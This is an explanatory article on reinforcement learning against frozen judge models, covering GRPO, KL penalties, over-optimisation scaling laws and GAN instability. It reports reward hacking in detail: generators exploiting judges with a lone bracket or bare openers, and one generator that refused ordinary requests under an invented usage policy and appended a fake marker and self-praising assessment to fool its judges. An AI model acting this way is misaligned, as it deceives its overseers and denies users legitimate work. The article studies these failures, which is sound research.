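# Adversarial training and self-play against a frozen judge

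## The generator, the judge and what is held fixed

Reinforcement learning can train a language model on any task where something scores the model's outputs. When no program can do the scoring, developers often use a second model: a classifier, a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people prefer) or a language model prompted for a verdict. The model being trained is the generator, or policy, and the model that scores is the judge. A judge is frozen if its weights don't change while the generator trains. The characteristic failure of such training is reward hacking, in which the judge's scores rise while the quality they are supposed to measure stays flat or falls.

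A maths experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates the full setup. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For each problem, the generator writes private reasoning and then a visible solution that ends in a final answer. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sees the problem and the visible solution and judges whether the final answer is right. It gives eight independent verdicts, and the reward is the share in favour, so six acceptances out of eight earn 0.75. A program also compares the final answer with a reference answer. This hidden check never affects the reward and only shows the experimenters where the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The judge is weaker than the generator by design. It could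 solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set up the same situation on one graphics card, with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, seven judges and problems with integer answers. Their hidden check uses rules to compare the boxed answer with the reference. It matched a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and in the other five the answer was correct but not boxed.

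### Three arrangements

Both of these set-ups have one generator, one frozen judge and no opponent. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a case where this failed badly. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with a reference solution, yet it consistently rewarded the generator for outputs that had shrunk to bare openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

Unlike a frozen judge, a co-trained judge learns during the run from the generator's recent outputs. This makes the judge the generator's opponent. It is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from those of a better source, while the generator is trained to produce outputs that the judge currently scores highly. Generative adversarial networks work this way. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to make a small model imitate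 a large one.

A frozen judge can also score two competing players. In the debate version of the DeepMind experiment, a critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both texts before it decides. If the generator receives reward r, the critic receives 1 − r. A single set of weights is trained in both roles, with a different prompt for each, which makes this self-play. Attacker-and-defender training has the same structure when a fixed safety classifier decides who won.

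People use "adversarial" for both co-trained judges and debates before a frozen judge, but only a co-trained judge can learn to reject an exploit after it appears. A frozen judge that accepts a bad answer will keep accepting it unless the other player adds text that changes the verdict.

### What "frozen" leaves open

Freezing the judge fixes only its weights. Developers still choose which text it receives, and that choice affects its errors. The DeepMind judge never sees the private reasoning. Lyu and colleagues pass on only the last boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters if the response has no box, so a response consisting of a single stray bracket reaches the judge unchanged. In a debate, a judge with the same weights receives a solution with a critique attached.

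The threshold for acceptance is a separate setting too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". At the default threshold of 0.5 on its stated probability, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and models trained on those verdicts learned to answer everything. The experimenters therefore also tried higher thresholds, at which the judge accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. Changing the threshold changed the judge's error rates even though the network stayed the same. For this reason *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts prompts, rubrics, thresholds and the rule for combining votes as parts of the reward, and recommends that developers version them with the model.

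A judge may also begin as a copy of the generator. Chi and colleagues start their judge from the generator's parameters and add a layer that outputs a score. In one comparison run, they freeze such a judge before the generator's reinforcement learning begins. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma-3-12B generator answered school maths problems and earned its reward from a self-judge. In one run, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 65.2% to 81.3% after a round of training, while the share that exactly matched the known answers fell from 24.2% to 23.4%. Approval rose in this way in three of five runs, so such inflation is not automatic, but a judge that shares the generator's origins may well share its mistakes.

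### One training step

Lyu and colleagues and Chi and colleagues both train with GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. (The DeepMind team used a proprietary algorithm, so what follows need not match their run in detail.)

A step starts from a prompt x. The generator, which writes output y with probability π(y|x), produces n outputs y₁, …, yₙ. The judge gives each output a reward rᵢ, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the output did against the others from the same prompt:

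Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the mean reward of the group, s is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The generator's weights θ then move in the direction

(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log π(yᵢ|x),

which makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule usually limits how much one batch of samples can change any output's probability. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a further network of roughly the generator's size to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without that network because the group mean takes its place.

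Many runs add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence D is the average, over the generator's outputs, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is a reference model, usually the generator as it stood before this training. D is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator puts more probability on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. GRPO subtracts β·D from the objective, so a larger β penalises moving away from the reference model more heavily. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and drew 64 outputs per question, while Lyu and colleagues used no penalty and drew eight. The penalty depends only on how far the generator has moved from the reference model, so it discourages a real improvement in mathematics as much as an exploit.

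Suppose the generator produces eight outputs for a hard problem. One is a correct solution, six are wrong solutions and one is only "{". If the judge accepts the correct solution and the "{", the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

| Output | Number | Hidden check | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | right | 1 | +1.62 |
| "{" | 1 | wrong | 1 | +1.62 |
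| Wrong solution | 6 | wrong | 0 | −0.54 |

The bracket gets the same advantage as the correct solution. For a group of eight outputs in which the judge accepts a share q, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of each accepted output as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). If the generator had missed the correct solution, the bracket would have been the only accepted output and its advantage would have been 2.47. When the judge accepts six outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of 0.54. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

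These figures depend on details that differ between implementations. They use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven; dividing by eight would change 1.62 to 1.73, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the choices that affect the estimate. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation, which would leave 0.75. Another, DAPO, filters out groups whose rewards are all equal. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it enlarges the advantages on such questions. None of these variants changes where the reward comes from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that an idealised proof that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any yes-or-no reward, and concludes that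 GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Measuring the judge

With a hidden check, every verdict falls into one of four classes. A true positive (TP) is a right answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a right answer that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it rejects. Two rates follow:

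true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Their difference is the judge's discrimination, J, also called Youden's index in statistics. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) connects J to the training step with a model in which the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ. Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q is again the share of outputs that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.8. When half the generator's answers are right, σ is 0.5 and the gap in average advantage is 1.6.

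J is an average over the generator's outputs, so it can hide how the judge treats outputs the generator rarely writes. One judge in the study by Lyu and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.979 on the untrained generator's answers but accepted "{" on 63% of problems. The accuracy was still high because the untrained generator almost never wrote "{" alone. A false-positive rate should therefore be reported with a description of the wrong outputs it covers. The rate can also rise during training, even though the judge's weights are fixed, because training changes the mix of outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same shift for reward models, which learn from the starting generator's outputs and then score outputs that differ from those more and more as the generator trains.

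The DeepMind team summarise their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts that have no relation to the truth. Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking. They prefer it to plain accuracy because the balance of right and wrong answers affects it less, but that balance still matters. The earlier judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.80 when half the answers are right and 0.62 when nine in ten are. Between 65% and 75% right, which is about the range in the DeepMind runs before any decline, its MCC would fall by only 0.03. A large drop in that range therefore points to the judge's errors. But if a generator goes from mediocre to excellent, the MCC will fall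 even if the judge's two rates stay the same, so it is safer to read those rates separately.

### Where the arrangements come from, and why judges stay frozen

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the co-trained judge in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), which trained one network to produce images and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police, alternated the updates, and warned that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator may collapse many inputs into the same output, now called mode collapse. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought learned reward models to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips and trained a network to predict their choices. Self-play is older than both.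 Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of positions by playing itself, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts. AlphaZero later started from random play and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules of the game scored the final position, which gave AlphaZero a fixed judge that, unlike any classifier or language model, made no mistakes.

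Developers still usually freeze a learned judge, mostly for practical reasons. Christiano and colleagues used a reward model because direct human scoring was "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Continued updates bring back part of that expense because they require fresh labels on the generator's latest outputs. Many tasks have no such labels, and Kenton and colleagues remark that anyone who had them would use them as the reward and skip the judge. Freezing also helps with reproducibility, because the same rule produces the scores at step 10 and step 1,000, and another team can repeat the run with the same weights, prompt and threshold.

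In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons while the generator trained. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, results were poor and the generator's behaviour could be strange. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

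## Why a generator drifts towards a fixed judge's errors

For a given prompt, a frozen judge assigns a fixed score r(y) to every possible output y. Without a KL penalty, the training objective is just the expected score Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the generator's probability of writing y. The judge's mistaken scores count towards this sum in the same way as its correct ones.

### The best response to a fixed judge

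The expected score is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest score of any output. If the generator moves a small probability δ from some output y to the top-scored output y*, the expected score rises by δ(r(y*) − r(y)), which is positive unless the two scores are equal. The expected score therefore reaches its maximum only when every output below the top score has probability zero.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse and stress that it doesn't depend on a faulty judge. The generator ends up writing only y* even if y* really is the best output. The judge's errors determine which output the generator collapses to. A language model can write an enormous number of outputs, and the one with the highest score is quite likely to be one that the judge overrates.

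A judge that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted output the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over the accepted outputs is then optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single output. If the judge wrongly accepts "{", that output is as good as a correct solution under the training objective. The generator's starting probabilities and random sampling determine which of them it learns.

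The same argument applies to generative adversarial networks. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the best generator for a fixed discriminator produces only the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each generator update in ordinary training therefore moves the generator part of the way towards producing only that image. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of the full collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". A frozen judge never receives the update that could interrupt this collapse.

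### What a KL penalty changes

With a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference model π₀, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each π(y) and add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

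where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a second derivation, which rewrites the objective as J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*). Since D is zero only when π equals π*, that is the only maximum.

An invented example shows what this formula implies. Before training, a generator gives correct answers with probability 0.20, ordinary wrong answers with probability 0.799 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The judge is fairly good, scoring correct answers at 0.95 and ordinary wrong answers at 0.65, but it scores the exploit at 1.0.

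| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.710 |
| 0.1 | 82.8% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 0.901 |
| 0.05 | 97.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.948 |
| 0.02 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.953 |
| 0.01 | 57.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 0.971 |
| 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 1.000 |

The judge's mean score rises all the way down the table, but accuracy peaks at about 98% near β = 0.04 and then falls almost to zero. While ordinary wrong answers are still common, most of the gain comes from replacing them with correct ones, because that raises the score by 0.30. Once they are gone, the generator can raise the score only by replacing correct answers with the exploit, which adds 0.05.

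The exploit overtakes correct answers when β falls below the difference in their scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. Here that threshold is 0.05/log 200, or about 0.0094. If the exploit had started ten times rarer, the threshold would fall only to 0.0066. Being rare at the start protects the generator less than one might expect because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

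A strict yes-or-no judge changes the result. If it always accepts both correct answers and the exploit, they score equally and the optimum preserves their starting ratio of 200 to 1. The exploit becomes more common relative to correct answers only if the judge accepts it more reliably. That can easily happen on hard problems, where the judge may reject some correct solutions or the generator hardly ever finds one.

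The values of β in the table also don't carry over directly to GRPO, because GRPO optimises standardised rewards (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025). In a group whose rewards have standard deviation s, a penalty coefficient of β has the same effect as βs would with raw rewards. For example, if β is 0.04 and s is 0.46, the equivalent coefficient is about 0.018. As the judge comes to accept nearly everything, s shrinks and the same β restrains the generator less.

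The penalised optimum keeps a non-zero probability on every output that the reference model could produce, but that probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, it is below 1% for correct answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the probability stays above zero and concludes that the generator can't collapse, but the proof doesn't support that conclusion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation better: the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL term only opposes it.

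Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either. The usual penalty averages over the trained generator's outputs. The forward version averages over the reference model's outputs, so it penalizes the generator for abandoning common outputs but very little for making a rare one more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under a forward penalty, the top-scored strategy receives at least 1 − β(1 − p)/Δ of the probability, where p is its starting probability and Δ is its lead in score over the runner-up. With β = 0.01, the exploit in the example would receive at least 80%, compared with 43% under the usual penalty.

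The formula also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a deliberately simple model that couldn't represent the ideal distribution. Under KL-controlled training, nearly all its outputs became valid, but their entropy, a measure of variety, fell towards zero. This happened with all eight starting models, although the simple model could represent distributions much closer to the ideal.

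### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used each as a frozen judge for a generator with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model then scored the generator's outputs, but these scores were not used in training.

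They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n outputs and the judge picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

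The coefficients a and b depend on the judge, and b is unrelated to the KL penalty β. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the prediction held.

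Larger judges did better. Under reinforcement learning, a stayed almost constant as the judge grew while b shrank, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, judges of every size performed little better than chance. A larger generator made less difference than Gao and colleagues had expected. The one with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same. They tried only two generator sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

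Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training answers, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The exploit in the table above is an extreme case of an output unlike the training data. Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of judge score brings, on average, V/(V + N) points of true quality, where V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the noise. True quality then still rises, though more slowly than the judge's score.

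Later work supports the general shape of these curves more strongly than their exact form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d had a similar error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes.

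The most direct follow-up comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

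σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound reproduces the early rise with √K that Gao and colleagues had observed. It also implies that the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

The experiments fit this prediction reasonably well. For the smallest judge, √(log M) fit the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But log M reached 0.990, so that judge's results barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a generator, so the formula for reinforcement learning is still untested on newer models. Gao and colleagues expected their laws to break down once generators could actively manipulate a judge, which theirs could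 not. A developer today can expect a rise followed by a plateau or fall, but has to find the peak with a hidden check because coefficients from 2022 can't be used to locate it.

### When the judge's scores carry no signal

A generator can also learn almost nothing from a judge. In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output D, the estimated probability that an image is real. In the original version, the generator minimises log(1 − D). If D comes from a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a raw score into a probability, the slope of this loss with respect to the raw score has size D. When the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001, the slope therefore has size 0.001, and the generator barely changes. To avoid this, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising log D instead, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 in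 the same case.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed that the problem is hard to avoid. Real and generated images each occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images, and the two parts barely overlap. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and its slope is zero almost everywhere on both parts. To test this, they trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations. After 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. With the log D version of the generator's loss, the gradients grew instead, but they became so noisy that the updates made the images worse.

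GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group, not the judge's gradient. If the judge accepts each output independently with probability q, the chance that all n outputs receive the same verdict is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.01, that is 92% for groups of eight and 53% for groups of 64. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that differences in difficulty between prompts make groups with identical verdicts more common than this formula predicts from the average acceptance rate. In one of its runs, 69% of 800 groups of four had no variation in reward.

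Groups without variation are common in ordinary runs too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed the logs of a standard run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight and found them in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens.

All these runs were about correctness, but the same arithmetic applies when the judge makes mistakes, and it then favours exploits. If the generator can't solve a problem and the judge correctly rejects all eight attempts, the generator learns nothing. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the whole update for that problem reinforces the wrong attempt. The training signal from hard problems can therefore come almost entirely from false positives.

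A universal exploit also removes the signal that might reverse it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that once the judge accepts everything the generator writes, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the generator. Without a penalty, nothing in training pushes the generator away from the exploit.

### When the judge moves too

Gao and colleagues estimated from their own curve that updating the judge, by retraining the reward model at k equal stages, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same from one stage to the next, but did not test this.

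Goodfellow and colleagues proved that adversarial training leads the generator to the true data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update and each update changes the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, training changes the network's weights instead, and in their experiments the discriminator took only one step per generator step.

A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

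x′ = x − h·y and y′ = y + h·x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²). With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. From x = 1 and y = 0, the players move to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2), circling the equilibrium as they drift outwards. After 100 steps they are 1.6 times as far away as at the start, and after 1,000 steps about 145 times. A smaller step slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it.

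Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a minimal generative adversarial network, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as ψ·x. When θ is above zero, the discriminator learns a slope ψ that pushes θ down. That slope is steepest just as θ reaches zero, so θ overshoots, and the same thing then happens from the other side. With the loss from the original 2014 GAN paper and a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous step multiplies small distances from the equilibrium by about 1.001, so the two players slowly spiral outward. If they update in turn instead, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

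Larger networks can cycle as well. Metz and colleagues trained a generator on data from eight clusters arranged in a ring. It moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. When they made its updates account for the discriminator's next ten steps, a technique they call unrolling, it spread over all eight.

A force that pulls the discriminator's slope towards zero damps the rotation in the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues proved that adding random noise to the real and generated data provides such a force, as does penalising the discriminator in proportion to the square of its slope. In the xy game, the corresponding penalty for the second player is (γ/2)y². With γ = 1 and steps of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average.

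Some popular stabilisers don't have this effect. On the same example, two versions of the Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different measure of distance between real and generated data, fail to converge when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator step. Giving the generator and discriminator different learning rates didn't help either. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) adopts a newer loss for a modern image generator, but training with that loss also circles the equilibrium unless developers add a penalty.

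For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence only when training starts close to equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. In their image experiments, the slope penalty kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution, where unpenalised training soon ended in mode collapse. A language model's judge scores discrete text, which has no comparable slope for the generator to follow, so these proofs don't transfer directly to language models.

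## Choosing a judge that will stay frozen

A developer who freezes the judge has to choose it before seeing what the trained generator will produce. Developers usually score candidate judges on a fixed set of labelled outputs and pick the most accurate one the budget allows. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that such static tests predict the outcome of training only roughly. In one experiment it reviews, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Finer differences in test scores predicted the outcome poorly. One trained verifier classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, yet added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. A checklist judge scored lower than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better generators.

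Better generators make errors that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. Models that could solve more problems were generally better judges, but on hard maths problems the benefit levelled off, and the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates stayed at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones carried an early mistake through a consistent argument. None of these generators had been trained to please the judge, so a false-positive rate measured on the starting generator's answers may be far too low for the same generator after it improves, even if it never finds an exploit.

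### Larger judges and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how judges with similar static scores hold up as rewards. They borrowed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to user requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores, using about 164,000 of these scored examples.

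The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, output a score directly. The reasoning judges, limited to 8 billion parameters because of the compute they required, wrote out their thinking before the score. They learned in two stages. In the first, distillation, they imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. In the second, they trained with GRPO on a reward that falls with the square of the scoring error. The second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

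Three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against each frozen judge for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. As the hidden check, the gold judge scored the generators' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the non-reasoning judges failed. Most generators reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1.

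With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the generators' gold scores still declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Static tests would not have predicted this. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge before generator training. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 means perfect agreement.

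| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the generators it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | rose, then fell |

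The 4B distilled judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, yet only generators trained against the distilled judge kept improving. Distillation made the difference, because a 4B reasoning judge without it failed much as a non-reasoning judge did, even though its agreement with the gold judge differed from the distilled judge's by less than one point.

The length of the reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues distilled three 8B judges from gold reasoning of different lengths. The judge with the shortest reasoning, about 43 tokens per verdict, had an agreement of 79.88 and was hacked most severely. The judge that used about 200 tokens trained stronger generators, and the one that used about 980 trained the strongest. Running a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute, and the standard runs used as many GPUs to host it as to train the generator.

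### When the gold judge is fooled as well

Generators trained by reasoning judges scored well, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the Llama generator trained by the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and cited a usage policy that it had invented to fit the request. It also wrote a fake end-of-response marker, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. In the example they print in full, the gold judge accepts the invented policy in its reasoning and gives the top score.

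Liu and colleagues had already added safeguards to the judge's prompt after seeing adversarial outputs in preliminary runs. They marked where the response began and ended, and instructed the judge to give a very low score to any response crafted to win a high one. They later rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular strategy, without success.

The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, and a score of 50 means parity. Liu and colleagues tested this generator on it, along with another Llama generator, which was trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs.

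| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style. Without it, the generator trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2 on creative writing and 97.2 on hard prompts, above every other model listed. This generator used a somewhat different method. It added detailed requirements to the user's request and then met them, which made the baseline's response look as if it had ignored instructions. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's own words.

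Among the generators trained with the scoring judges, only Llama reached this level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the base model explains the difference. A developer who tried only Qwen generators might have underestimated the exploit.

Liu and colleagues think distillation works because it supervises the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. The outputs suggest another explanation, which they did not test separately. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so that whatever fools the copy tends to fool the original. This would fit the results for an untuned Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, which quickly gave generators high scores while their gold scores improved only a little. Copying can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 was not the model being copied.

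In this design, a falling gold score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one is much weaker evidence of quality. The gold judge is also a language model, so the generator may have learned to exploit flaws that both judges share. The same problem can arise in any run whose only hidden check is a stronger model. Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed such exploitation.

### Rubrics

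A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, which should make it depend less on a vague impression of quality. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for every prompt and gave the rubrics to a 14B non-reasoning judge. Agreement rose from 41.73 to 60.90 for an untuned judge but by only about two points for a fine-tuned one, and the generators trained on the fine-tuned judge's scores still hacked it.

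Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong rubric judge on medical and science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B generator with each judge, using the same rubrics and settings. For the hidden check, three frontier models from different companies applied the same criteria.

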